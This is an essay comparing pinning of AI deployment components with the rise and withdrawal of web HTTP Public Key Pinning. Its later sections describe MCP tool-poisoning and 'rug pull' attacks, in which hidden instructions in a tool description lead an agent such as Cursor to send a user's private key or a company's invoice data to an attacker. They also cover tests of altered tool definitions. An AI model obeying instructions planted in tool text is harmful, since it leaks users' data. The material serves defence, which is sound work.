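# Strict pinning and safe updating of AI deployments: lessons from web key pinning

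## What AI deployments pin, and what a pin does

To pin a software component, the operator of a system stores a value for it, such as a version name or a fingerprint of its contents, and the system then accepts only a component that matches. Programmers have long pinned the code libraries their programs depend on. Companies that build on AI models can also pin the model, its instructions, the tools it can call and the network addresses it can reach. Suppliers change these things often, and an unreviewed change can break a system or open it to attack. A pin blocks all such changes, including those that repair faults.

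### The parts of one deployment

An airline might run a customer-service agent on its website. The agent is a program on the airline's servers. It sends each passenger's message to a large language model that another company hosts. The model replies with text for the passenger or a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up or cancels a booking. The program carries out the request and sends back the result, and the exchange continues until the passenger has an answer. Researchers study similar agents with τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent gets a written policy, tools that only read records, and tools that change them. It passes a task only if the database ends up in the right state and a list of written assertions holds.

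The agent's control configuration is the group of settings that decide which model runs, what rules it runs under, and which tools and network destinations it can use. This configuration has seven parts, and outsiders can change at least four of them without asking the airline.

The model weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. The airline never holds them. Its program names a model in every request, and the provider runs that model. If the name is an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model, the weights can change overnight. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) followed DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

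The provider runs a serving layer around the weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists three parts of this layer that can change while the weights stay the same: the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them, and the sampling logic that picks each next word from the model's probabilities. Customers may notice such changes only through the agent's behaviour, though some providers announce changes made under an unchanged model name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that on 25 September the company fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the airline's passengers were sending photographs of damaged luggage, its agent may have read them differently from that day on, even though the airline had changed nothing.

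The airline's own staff write the system prompt, the instructions that the program sends to the model before the passenger's words. The prompt can be long. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the written rules for each τ²-bench domain it used run to hundreds of lines, covering bookings, cancellations, refunds and payments. A model can misread or ignore such rules, so operators often add permission rules in ordinary code outside the model to block forbidden tool calls whatever the model writes. The same paper did this by translating the airline and retail rules into Datalog, a logic language that a program can evaluate before each call. Both the prompt and the coded rules count as policy.

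A tool definition gives the model a tool's name, description and input fields. The airline may well get its tool definitions from someone else. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, the agent requests the current list from a tool server. In the version of 28 July 2026, each list comes with a time-to-live, which is how long the agent can reuse its copy, and the server notifies the agent of changes only if the agent has subscribed. The company that runs a booking server can therefore reword a tool's description between conversations, and the model will treat the new wording as guidance on when to use the tool.

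An allowlist of network addresses limits where the agent's machine can connect, including in cases that the permission rules miss. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a rule that forbids the download command curl. The rule matches the command as the model usually types it, but not the same program called by its full path or wrapped in another shell command. Anthropic points administrators to a list of permitted domains for network limits that do not depend on the text of a command.

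The last items are the software packages the airline used to build its program. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide to building this kind of system, has the reader install three Python packages with one command that gives no version numbers. Two new servers that run this command a month apart may end up with different code.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) is evidence that the model isn't the only part of a deployment that matters for safety. It reports that the software around a fixed model changed how well the model complied with banking conduct rules, and that the effect differed from model to model. If an airline pinned only its model, its agent could still start to break the refund policy.

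### Hashes, names and signatures

The strictest pin stores a hash. A hash function is a public algorithm that turns a file of any size into a short string; the common one, SHA-256, gives 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one comma in the system prompt gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. To enforce the pin, the program computes the hash H(x) of each file x it receives and accepts the file only if H(x) equals the stored value p, so the pin fixes the file's exact content. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies every deployment by such a hash, so someone who tested a model there and wrote down the hash can check later that the deployment is the same to the last bit. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other fifteen providers and hosts they examined.

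A version name is weaker because somebody else decides what it refers to. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists two names for one model, the alias gpt-5 and the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, which is a fixed version. Programs that use only the alias are common enough that Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, listed the habit among nine poor coding practices. They object that weights, prompts and safety filters can all change without any edit to the customer's code. They recommend naming the snapshot, recording it with every run and moving to a new one through a formal change process. However, aliases and snapshots can look alike. In Anthropic's scheme, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot.

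An operator can also use digital signatures to pin the party who vouches for the content. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that file and was made with the matching private key. The operator stores the public key and accepts any file with a valid signature, so new versions don't require a new pin. This is convenient when the signer is careful, but if the signer makes a mistake or someone steals the private key, a bad file can also pass the check.

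What the airline receives determines which of these it can use. It can hash a text file on its own disk, but it cannot hash weights that never leave the provider's data centre, so for those it has to rely on a name and the provider's promise about that name.

| Part of the configuration | Who can change it | What the airline could pin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The model's provider | The snapshot's name |
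| Serving layer | The model's provider | Only the settings it sends with each request |
| System prompt | The airline's staff | A hash of the text |
| Permission rules | The airline's staff | A hash of the rules file |
| Tool definitions | Whoever runs the tool server | A hash of each definition |
| Network allowlist | The airline's staff | A hash of the list, and the key each destination must present |
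| Software packages | The packages' authors | A version number with a hash, or the author's public key |

### How a browser checks a website

The web relies on signers called certificate authorities (CAs), organisations that browsers trust to vouch for sites' public keys. When a browser connects to the airline's site, the site presents a certificate, a document that binds its domain name to a public key and carries a CA's signature. Before signing, the CA has to check that the applicant controls the domain. Google's *How Chrome Root Program Keeps Users Safe* (2023) explains that the CA can do this by choosing a random value and looking for it on the site. The CA usually signs the site's certificate with an intermediate certificate, which is in turn signed with a root certificate. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) explains that this chain is valid only if it ends at a root in the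 root store, a list that the browser or the operating system carries. Browser makers can revise that list quickly. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), within 24 hours of its release a changed list typically reaches the copies of Chrome that accept such updates, without any action by the user.

A valid chain proves only that some trusted CA signed the certificate, not that the airline's own CA did. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing in the basic design stops a CA from creating certificates for any name, and cites DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, as proof that the danger is real. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) notes that a dishonest CA in the root store could in theory impersonate every website, including those that never did business with it. Even if the airline chooses its CA carefully,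 it still depends on the weakest CA in the store. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), a 2015 standard, was meant to close this gap by letting a site tell browsers which keys to accept. An AI agent has the same gap if its allowlist holds only domain names, because it then relies on ordinary certificates alone to identify the server at a permitted address.

### When the unreviewed change is a fix

Drift is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that its operator did not choose or review. The change may be good or bad. OpenAI's repair to image encoding made its models better, but it was still drift for a customer who hadn't read the notice. A safety patch is an update that closes a known security or safety fault, such as a package release that fixes a vulnerability or a permission rule that blocks a tool attackers have learned to misuse.

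Pins exist to prevent drift, but they also block new safety patches. Suppose the airline has pinned a package by its hash. If the package's author discovers a flaw and publishes a corrected version, the new hash will differ from the stored one, and the airline's system will refuse the update. It would also refuse a poisoned version published by an attacker who had broken into the author's account. The system cannot distinguish the two cases because comparing hashes shows only whether the content changed. The airline therefore keeps running the flawed version until it has reviewed the fix.

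A cleverer comparison would not resolve this conflict. To accept the fix at once, the airline needs a reason to trust it other than its own review, and the obvious one is the author's signature. But if the airline accepts changes because the author signed them, it accepts everything else the author signs. The conflict also varies across the configuration. Changes to the provider's serving layer arrive whatever the airline pins, so the airline gets fixes to that layer promptly but has no protection against other changes to it.

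A pin can also cause trouble when a provider retires an old model, because a program pinned to a retired snapshot stops working. Abraham and Bucknall record that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud platform kept listing the model until 10 September. Two customers who had pinned the model would have had deadlines 143 days apart, depending on where they bought it.

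Any system with checks needs a rule for what happens when a check fails or cannot run. It can fail closed, which means stopping, or fail open, which means carrying on without the check. Claude Code can do either. Organisations can set its permission rules centrally, and each copy of the program fetches them from Anthropic's servers when it starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the usual default is to fail open: if the fetch fails on a machine that has never received the rules, the program starts without them, though any rules that administrators installed on the machine itself still apply. A machine with an earlier copy carries on under the old rules, which is a milder case because it still has a policy, though possibly one that lacks the latest correction. Administrators can make the program fail closed by switching on a setting called forceRemoteSettingsRefresh, which makes it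 exit if it cannot get fresh rules. Anthropic warns that users will then be unable to start the program if its server is unreachable. Each machine stores the setting and enforces it at later starts, before receiving a new response from the server.

An operator can respond in four ways. It can pin strictly, fixing every part it can to reviewed content and changing a part only after someone has reviewed the replacement. It can take updates as they arrive, on the assumption that suppliers find and repair faults sooner than customers could review the updates. It can use replaceable pins, which expire on a set date and come with a backup pin, a stored value for a spare key or version, so that losing the one in use does not lock the system. Or it can monitor changes, letting them through where it cannot or will not block them, and test the agent's behaviour often enough to catch drift early.

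## How web browsers tried key pinning and withdrew it

### A false certificate for Google

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, the Dutch CA, and used its servers to sign certificates for websites that had never been its customers. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. The intruder took over web servers at the edge of DigiNotar's network on 17 June, reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it could find, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the intrusion, but it had missed a certificate that was valid for Gmail and Google's other subdomains.

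In August someone used this certificate for a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker can read or change the traffic between a visitor and the real site. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. They identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more, because the intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers and tampered with their logs. Nobody could reliably tell DigiNotar's genuine certificates from false ones any more, so software makers had to drop its CAs from their trust lists.

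The false certificate passed the ordinary browser check because its chain ended at a trusted root. Chrome also checked it against a list, built into the browser, of keys to accept for Google's own sites. Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) reports that Chrome detected the fraud and protected its users. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, traced the first known public mention of the attack to a forum post by a user in Iran who had seen Chrome's warning. By then the attack had been running at full strength for about three weeks. Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017) credits the built-in keys with exposing another bad certificate in 2012, which the CA TURKTRUST had issued by mistake.

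Google also let other organisations add their keys to Chrome's list. But as Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016) explains, maintaining such a list is slow manual work that does not scale to the whole web. Google's engineers therefore proposed that each site send browsers its own pins.

### How the standard worked

Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, set out the rules of HPKP. All three worked at Google, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published their text as RFC 7469. If the airline had adopted it, the airline's server would have added a line like this, called a header, to every page it sent over an encrypted connection:

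`Public-Key-Pins: pin-sha256="hash of key A"; pin-sha256="hash of key B"; max-age=5184000; includeSubDomains`

Each pin is the SHA-256 hash of a public key. The key can be the site's own or belong to an intermediate or root certificate further up the chain. The pin covers only the key, so the airline can get a new certificate for the same key without changing its pins.

On a first visit the browser has no pins for the site and can make only the ordinary check, an arrangement known as trust on first use. Someone who intercepts that first connection with a false but valid certificate goes undetected, and can even plant pins of their own. The browser then decides whether to store the pins in the header. Write C for the set of hashes of all the keys in the site's certificate chain, and P for the set of pins. The browser stores P only if the connection had no errors and two conditions hold:

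- C ∩ P is not empty, so at least one pin matches a key that the site is using now.
- P \ C is not empty, so at least one pin matches no key in the chain. This is the backup pin.

On every later visit, the browser computes C from the chain it receives and compares it with the stored P. The visit goes ahead if the two sets share at least one member. Otherwise, the browser must treat the mismatch as a non-recoverable error, closing the connection and giving the visitor no option to continue. In the terms used for AI deployments, the check fails closed. It also runs before the server can send any header, so a site that fails the check cannot send that browser corrected pins.

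Browsers may skip the pin test for chains that end at a root that a user or an employer has installed on the machine, which lets company firewalls inspect traffic. Netcraft's *Secure websites shun HTTP Public Key Pinning* points out that this exception left a hole, because Dell and Lenovo had both sold computers with such a root and its private key installed.

The max-age value sets how many seconds the browser keeps the pins. Each valid header replaces the stored pins and restarts the countdown, and a max-age of zero deletes them. A short period gives little protection to people who visit rarely, while a long one keeps a wrong pin in force for longer. Evans and his co-authors thought there was probably no ideal maximum. They suggested around 60 days as a balance and let browsers decide whether to impose a cap.

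The includeSubDomains option applies a site's pins to all its subdomains, which can cause trouble when different teams run different parts of a domain. Suppose the airline's main site pins keys A and B for all subdomains, while the booking team's subdomain uses and pins keys G and H. A customer who goes to the booking page first can load it, but if the customer visits the main site first, the browser stores A and B for the whole domain and then blocks the booking page, even though its certificate is valid.

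Sites could test their pins before enforcing them by using a second header, Public-Key-Pins-Report-Only. It made the browser check the pins and report any failure to an address the site chose, without blocking the visitor or storing the pins. Stark announced reporting for Chrome 46 in *Rolling out public key pinning with HPKP reporting*.

The compulsory backup pin was the standard's main protection against accidents. The operator created a second key pair, stored it offline and published a hash of its public key. If the first private key was lost or stolen, the operator could get a certificate for the spare key, and every browser with stored pins would accept it at once. But browsers received only the hash, so they couldn't check whether anybody still held the spare private key.

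Evans and colleagues described a trade-off between "pin specificity and maximal reduction of the scope of issuers" and the flexibility and resilience of the site's identity. A site that pins only its own key is safe from every CA, but it is cut off from its visitors if it loses that key. As a compromise, they proposed pinning the key of the CA that issues the site's certificates. The site can then change its own key freely, and an attacker has to get a certificate from that one CA instead of from any of hundreds.

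They also advised operators to have a different CA certify the backup key in advance and to practise switching to it, since "an untested backup is no backup at all". Operators should begin in report-only mode, then move to a max-age of minutes or a few hours and lengthen it as they gain confidence.

### How Smashing Magazine locked out its readers

Smashing Magazine, an online magazine for web designers, did not take the slow route when it changed its key. From 21 to 25 October 2016, most of its returning visitors saw a security warning or an "offline" page instead of the site. Biilmann, who runs the web hosting company Netlify, helped with the repair. Biilmann's *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* reproduces the two headers involved.

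The first header contained three pins (A, B and C), includeSubDomains and a max-age of 31,536,000 seconds, or 365 days. Key A belonged to the site's certificate, which was about to expire. The staff obtained a new certificate with a new key, D. They replaced A with D in the header, kept B, C and the max-age unchanged, and put the new certificate and header online at the same time.

If a reader had visited in September, their browser had stored the pins {A, B, C} for a year. The new certificate's chain contained D but none of those three, so the browser closed the connection before receiving the header that listed D. The site could not return to the old certificate, because it had expired by then and browsers would have rejected it.

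The magazine's backup pins, B and C, appeared in both headers. They didn't help because a backup pin only works when the server presents the matching key, and the staff had made a new key instead of using one they had already pinned. Biilmann does not explain whose keys B and C were. The fix used key A and took some trouble, which suggests that the magazine could not readily use B or C.

The magazine could restore access because HPKP pins keys, not certificates. The locked-out readers' browsers still accepted key A, even though its certificate was no longer valid, so a new certificate for that key would work. Biilmann describes the steps in *How To Issue A New SSL Certificate With An Old SSL Key*. The magazine's web host first reported that its copy of the old private key needed a password that nobody had. But web servers usually keep an unprotected copy of the key so that they can restart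 without someone typing a password, and the host found that copy.

Switching straight to a certificate for A would have locked out a different group, the people who first visited after the change and whose browsers had stored {D, B, C}. So the magazine kept the certificate for D for a few more hours and sent a header with all four pins and a max-age cut to one day. The browsers of people who came back during those hours stored A too. The magazine then ordered and installed a certificate for key A.

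| When the reader last got through | Pins stored in the browser | Certificate for key D | Certificate for key A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | A, B, C | Blocked | Accepted |
| Just after the change | D, B, C | Accepted | Blocked |
| While the four-pin header was up | D, A, B, C | Accepted | Accepted |

Readers described in the middle row still could not reach the magazine's site unless they cleared their stored pins or used another browser. According to Biilmann, the magazine lost thousands of visitors.

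The staff could have made the change safely by renewing the certificate with key A, which no reader would have noticed, or by announcing D well ahead. A browser that visits just before a new pin first appears keeps the old set for the full max-age, so the server must keep presenting an old key for that long. With a max-age of 365 days, Smashing Magazine would have had to publish D a year before relying on it. With the suggested 60 days, it would have needed two months.

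This failure was much worse than a wrong pin usually is because the pins were stored in readers' browsers, where Smashing Magazine could not change them. When an airline pins a software package, the stored hash is in a file on its own server, and an engineer can correct it in a minute. Most pins in an AI deployment are like the airline's. The Claude Code setting that makes the program exit if it cannot get fresh rules is more like a browser's pin, because each user's machine stores it.

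### Pins that an attacker sets

Browsers accepted pins from anyone who controlled a site, even briefly, including an intruder on the server, a previous owner of the domain name or someone with a false certificate. Evans and colleagues called abuse of this ability "hostile pinning".

Qualys described a version in which the victim has never used HPKP. An attacker breaks into a server, installs their own keys and starts sending a header that pins them. The site works normally, so its owner is unlikely to notice, and more visitors' browsers store the pins each week. Then the attacker removes the keys from the server. The owner can clean the machine and buy a new certificate, but returning visitors' browsers will reject it. The attacker still holds the backup key and can offer to sell it. Speakers at the DEF CON security conference in 2016 named this attack RansomPKP.

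Evans and his co-authors had seen the danger and relied mainly on the time limit, since hostile pins last only as long as the browser's maximum max-age. But a shop could still lose two months of returning customers, and the 60-day cap was optional. Early drafts had included a ramp-up period, during which a browser had to see the same pins repeatedly before enforcing them fully. The working group dropped it, probably because nobody could settle how to judge continuity, according to Qualys. In the final version, a browser could enforce pins after seeing a single header with one active pin and one backup.

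One reader who replied to Qualys defended HPKP by arguing that RansomPKP only makes an existing break-in more damaging, since the attacker must already control the server. When Google announced in 2017 that it would remove HPKP, Palmer knew of no confirmed or even rumoured case of RansomPKP (*Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, 2017). Palmer still counted the risk against the standard because it also threatened sites that had never chosen to use pins.

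### When Chrome stopped trusting a CA

Pins could also get in the way of an urgent security decision. In August 2016 the code-hosting company GitHub told Google that a CA called WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) reported that a public investigation then found WoSign had knowingly broken the rules for issuing certificates. The investigation also found that WoSign had bought another CA, StartCom, and that the managers of both companies had tried to mislead browser makers about the purchase.

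Google withdrew its trust in stages. Chrome 56 rejected any certificate that either company issued after 21 October 2016. It still accepted older certificates if they met Chrome's rules on public logging or belonged to one of a limited set of known customers, but later versions were to reduce and then remove these exceptions. Whalley warned that some customers' certificates would no longer work.

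Chantler, in *How Chrome 57 and StartSSL broke my website*, describes how this affected his small site, which used both StartCom and HPKP. The certificate dated from June 2014, so he had assumed that the October cut-off did not affect it, but Chrome 57 blocked the site when it came out in March 2017. Without pinning, he could have restored access within minutes by getting a free certificate from Let's Encrypt, an automated CA. But his visitors' browsers would only accept a certificate that matched a key they had already pinned. He had followed the usual advice and kept his backup keys on an offline machine, which he was away from at the time. He had also pinned a root key of COMODO, a different CA, apparently in case he later changed provider, so he was able to restore the site by buying a certificate that chained to that root.

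Google's decision caused this outage, and the pins only made the repair harder. A site that had pinned only StartCom keys would have had to wait for its pins to expire, because Chrome would have rejected any chain with a StartCom key as untrusted and any other chain for failing the pin test. Netcraft had noticed the same risk at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, whose support site had pinned two keys, both belonging to the CA DigiCert. If DigiCert had been forced to stop issuing certificates just when Mozilla needed a new one, visitors could have lost access to the site for up to 15 days.

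Other operators with StartCom certificates made the move without trouble. Bhatia (2016), in *bettercrypto.org cert blocked in chrome 56*, had moved pinned sites to Let's Encrypt and said the most important step was to make the software reuse the existing private key. In the same mailing-list discussion, Elde (2016) suggested pinning the site's current key, its backup key and the keys of its two most trusted CAs. The site could then take its own keys to any CA, or get a certificate for a new key from either of those two. Browsers would still reject a false certificate from any other CA. Chantler's pins were close to this arrangement, partly by luck.

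### Few sites, and many mistakes

Very few sites ever adopted HPKP. In August 2016 the security researcher Scott Helme scanned the million most popular websites and found 375 that enforced pins and another 76 that used report-only mode. Qualys compared this with the roughly 30,000 sites in the same scan that used HSTS, a simpler header that makes browsers require an encrypted connection.

Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, counted certificates instead of popular sites. In its March 2016 survey, fewer than 4,100 certificates, 0.09% of the total, came with an HPKP header. Netcraft's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* found that around a third of the sites had made a mistake that stopped the header from working, which left fewer than 3,000 certificates with real protection. The most common mistake was leaving out the backup pin, and 25% of the servers listed only one pin. More than 1% got the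 pin's syntax wrong, for instance by naming a nonexistent hash algorithm, "SHA245". The investigative newsroom ProPublica left the quotation marks off the pins on the site where it receives confidential documents.

These errors locked nobody out, because browsers ignore an invalid header and treated the sites as if they had no pins. The backup rule therefore served its purpose by stopping about a thousand servers from enforcing a policy with no spare key. But browsers showed no visible sign of the problem, so many administrators probably never knew that their pins weren't protecting their sites.

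Sites with working pins differed widely in which keys they pinned and for how long. Netcraft reported that GitHub, the busiest site with HPKP, pinned two CA root keys and set a max-age of 300 seconds. A mistake could lock users out for only five minutes, but an attacker just had to wait until a user had been away for longer than that. The image library Pixabay pinned its own key and one backup for a year. This protected it against every dishonest CA, but losing both keys would have locked out every returning visitor.

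Few sites adopted HPKP, partly because the standard was new, Internet Explorer, Edge and Safari did not support it, and many site owners had never heard of it. The low risk to most sites was also a reason not to use it, since false certificates are rare and attackers are more likely to want one for a bank or a mail service than for a magazine. Biilmann made this argument after the October failure, but made an exception for major banks and sites for whistleblowers. Some defenders of HPKP agreed that it suited only high-risk sites and saw nothing wrong with a small user base.

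But some sites that had little need of HPKP adopted it to get a good grade. Helme ran a free service that rated websites' security headers and gave its top mark, A+, only to sites with HPKP. Chantler set up pins as part of an effort to earn that mark. In *im giving up on hpkp* (2017), Helme reported a worrying number of emails from people who had broken their sites or could not get browsers to accept their pins, and proposed to stop requiring HPKP for an A+. These self-inflicted failures troubled Helme much more than RansomPKP did.

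Helme also complained that pinning discouraged operators from replacing their private keys often. Frequent replacement is good practice because a stolen key becomes useless once the site stops using it, even if nobody noticed the theft. Helme wanted to change keys at every certificate renewal, and to have each new server generate its own key and destroy it when the server shut down. Under HPKP, each change of a pinned site key takes planning, and Helme expected that most people who pinned one would keep it for too long. The delay matters most in an emergency, such as when an operator dismisses an administrator who has access to the private keys and would normally replace them that day. Alice Wonder, to whom Elde was replying, objected that HPKP requires the old keys to stay in service until the new pins have been in the header for longer than the max-age. A pinned backup key avoids that wait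 once, but the operator then needs another backup.

Backup keys can also become obsolete before anyone needs them. After two years in a safe, a key may be too short for current rules or of a type that browsers no longer support. A reader of Qualys' article nearly had this problem when Chrome, with very little warning, dropped support for secp521r1, a key type that several of the reader's pinned sites used. The reader avoided it because they were also running ordinary RSA certificates.

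### Google's decision to remove it

On 27 October 2017 Palmer, who had co-written the standard, proposed removing key pinning from Chrome. He gave three reasons: site owners found it hard to choose a set of pins that was guaranteed to work, they risked making their own sites unusable, and an attacker with a false certificate could use pins against any site.

The first reason is that a site owner cannot see which keys will be in the certificate chain on each visitor's machine. The browser or operating system decides which roots to trust, and CAs decide which intermediates to use and how to link them. A chain that passes on one machine may therefore contain different keys on another. In early 2016 Let's Encrypt moved all its new certificates from an intermediate called X1 to one called X3. According to Netcraft, X1's key was pinned more often than any other, by more than 9% of the sites in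 its survey. Let's Encrypt had never guaranteed that it would stay with X1, but those sites kept working after the change because X3 happened to use the same key.

Palmer planned to remove the header in Chrome 67, due on about 29 May 2018. The pins built into the browser would stay until Chrome required every publicly trusted certificate to appear in public logs. He recommended those logs, known as Certificate Transparency, to site owners as a safer defence. Edge and Safari had never supported HPKP, so Firefox would be the main browser still supporting it, and its developers had given no official signal about their plans.

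Several people objected in the replies. One, posting as jbash, thought it unreasonable to judge such a technology after a couple of years, when most websites are slow even to install software updates. jbash argued that adoption might take ten or fifteen years, as it had for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, and that Google should give pinning at least another five years because Chrome already contained the code. Another respondent pointed out that a public log reveals a false certificate only after a CA has issued it, whereas a pin stops the browser from accepting it.

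The complaint about time is a fair response to the adoption figures, because HPKP had been a standard for only two and a half years and half the major browsers had never supported it. It is a weaker response to Palmer's three reasons, because five more years would not have made CAs' chains more predictable or stopped attackers from setting hostile pins. Design changes might have helped with these problems, and Qualys had suggested several in 2016: bring back the ramp-up period, restrict pinning to sites that had shown some competence, give browsers a way to undo broken pins, and let owners name two or three trusted CAs without working out which keys those CAs use. Palmer's notice did not discuss any of them, and Google withdrew HPKP without trying them.

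## The case for strict pinning

Advocates of strict pinning for AI deployments mostly want operators to keep the pins on their own machines, where, unlike HPKP's pins, they are easy to correct. They argue that approving a component means little if its supplier can change it the next day. Security engineers make this argument about the tools that agents use, and code-quality researchers make it about model names.

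### How a tool can change after approval

Most of the engineers' examples involve tools that agents load through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In MCP's terms, the airline's program is a client and the booking company's program is a server. The client puts the server's tool definitions alongside the airline's system prompt in the model's context, the text the model receives before it replies.

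The model therefore reads the booking company's wording much as it reads the airline's own instructions. Such wording can be roughly as long as a short book. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* reports that the definitions from GitHub's MCP server take up about 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) points out that a harmful description can influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool. Asking the user to confirm each call doesn't prevent that.

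Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) calls it a "rug pull" when a server changes a tool's description after the client has approved it. In one experiment, Invariant Labs hid instructions in the description of a simple arithmetic tool, and the coding agent Cursor followed them and sent its user's private key file to an outside server. Cursor asked for confirmation but did not show the full contents of the call. In a second experiment, a description from one server changed how the agent used an email tool from another, trusted server. Both descriptions were harmful from the start, so a careful reviewer could have rejected them. A rug pull changes the description after that review, so Invariant Labs recommended pinning each tool by a hash.

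In June 2026 Microsoft described how a changed tool description could expose a finance department's data. The team connects its agent to an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details, and the system's owner approves the service. Later a developer updates the service. The tool's name and the summary that people see stay the same, but the description now includes an instruction to attach a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to each request. An analyst asks a routine question and gets a normal answer, while the invoice data goes to an attacker. Each step is within the agent's permissions. Microsoft advises reviewing a changed tool description as strictly as a changed system prompt.

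The scenario depends on a client that accepts new descriptions without asking the user again. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states that clients did not alert users when a definition changed. Some add-on tools already gave such alerts by then, including one that Trail of Bits released in 2025.

### Pinning a definition step by step

The defence takes five steps:

1. The client puts the definition in a standard form. MCP definitions are in JSON, a text format in which the same fields can come in any order, so the client sorts them and fixes the spacing. Otherwise a harmless reordering would change the hash.
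2. It computes a hash of the result.
3. After a person has reviewed the definition, the client stores the hash together with the server's address.
4. Each time it loads the tool, it repeats the first two steps and compares the new hash with the stored one.
5. If they differ, it withholds the tool from the model and asks a person to approve the new version.

The operator should also keep the approved text, because a hash shows that something changed but not what. Trail of Bits' mcp-context-protector uses a saved copy like this. It runs between the client and the server and blocks everything from a new server until the user has reviewed the server's configuration. If a tool's description or inputs change later, the program blocks only that tool, but if the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

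Ugochukwu (2026), in *Your AI Agent Trusts Every Tool It's Ever Been Introduced To*, gives sample code for a similar gateway, which sends mismatches to a review queue but automatically approves any tool it has not met before. A server that cannot change an approved tool unnoticed could therefore get a new one approved under another name. HPKP's trust on first use had a comparable weakness.

### Which fields the hash has to cover

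Suppose the booking company offers this tool, and the airline approves it:

```json
{
  "name": "find_booking",
  "description": "Find a booking by its reference.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reference": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Six-character booking reference"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A month later the company adds a second input under `properties`:

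```json
"passport_number": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "The passenger's passport number, if known"
}
```

The tool's name and main description have not changed. If the approval screen shows only those two fields and the client hashes only what is shown, the hashes match and nobody hears about the change. But the model also reads the list of inputs. If a passenger has typed a passport number into the chat, the model may now send it to the booking company. The company may have a good reason for this, such as telling apart two passengers with the same name, but the airline should get to decide whether to share the number.

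A programmer posting as jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project, tested how much the choice of fields matters. The test used eight harmful changes, which a pin should catch, and three harmless ones, which it should ignore. With the fields sorted and internal cross-references resolved, the results were:

| What the hash covers | Harmful changes caught, of 8 | Harmless changes flagged, of 3 |
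| --- | --- | --- |
| Name only | 0 | 0 |
| Name and description | 2 | 1 |
| All fields that MCP defines | 6 | 1 |
| Everything the server sent | 7 | 1 |
| Everything, after removing invisible characters and extra spaces | 6 | 0 |

The programmer built the changes to probe particular fields, so the scores don't predict how many real attacks a pin would catch, but they do show what each design misses. Sorting the fields and resolving the references reduced false alarms without missing any more harmful changes. Without those steps, the hash of the whole definition caught the same seven harmful changes but flagged all three harmless ones. Cleaning up the text before hashing made the hash miss one harmful change, which used invisible characters to alter the order in which the description appears on screen. The clean-up deleted those characters before the client computed the hash.

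No hash detected the eighth change because the definition itself stayed the same. It pointed to a document on another website for its list of inputs, and somebody edited that document. A client can deal with this by refusing such definitions or by pinning the outside document as well.

Covering only what the model reads is not quite enough either. The July 2026 version of MCP lets a definition mark an input so that the client also copies its value into a header of the web request, where intermediate machines on the network may be able to read it. This mark can expose a password without affecting the model. Operators also can't easily tell which fields a model receives. Anthropic's interface rejects tool fields other than the name, description and input list, while OpenAI's accepted an unknown field without indicating whether the model would see it. FastMCP's *Tool Fingerprinting*, part of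 the manual for a popular MCP programming kit, leaves the choice of fields to each application. An operator who is unsure can avoid the problem by hashing everything.

The same project tested whether models behave differently after changes that a description-only pin would miss. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each received 60 calls, with six trials for each of five kinds of change and 30 trials on the original definitions. Most of the changes made no measurable difference. The exception was an added input whose default value was an outside web address. Claude refused the task in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Terra used the tool in all six and sent an argument that the approved version did not allow, though it never filled in the outside address. Six trials on one task are too few to compare the two models in general, but they give an operator little reason to rely on the model to catch a bad definition.

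The pin also has to belong to the right server. jkelly-dev1 set up a second server with the same name and definition as the first. The second server passed the check when the pin was stored under the server's self-reported name, but not when the pin was tied to the launch command in the operator's own configuration.

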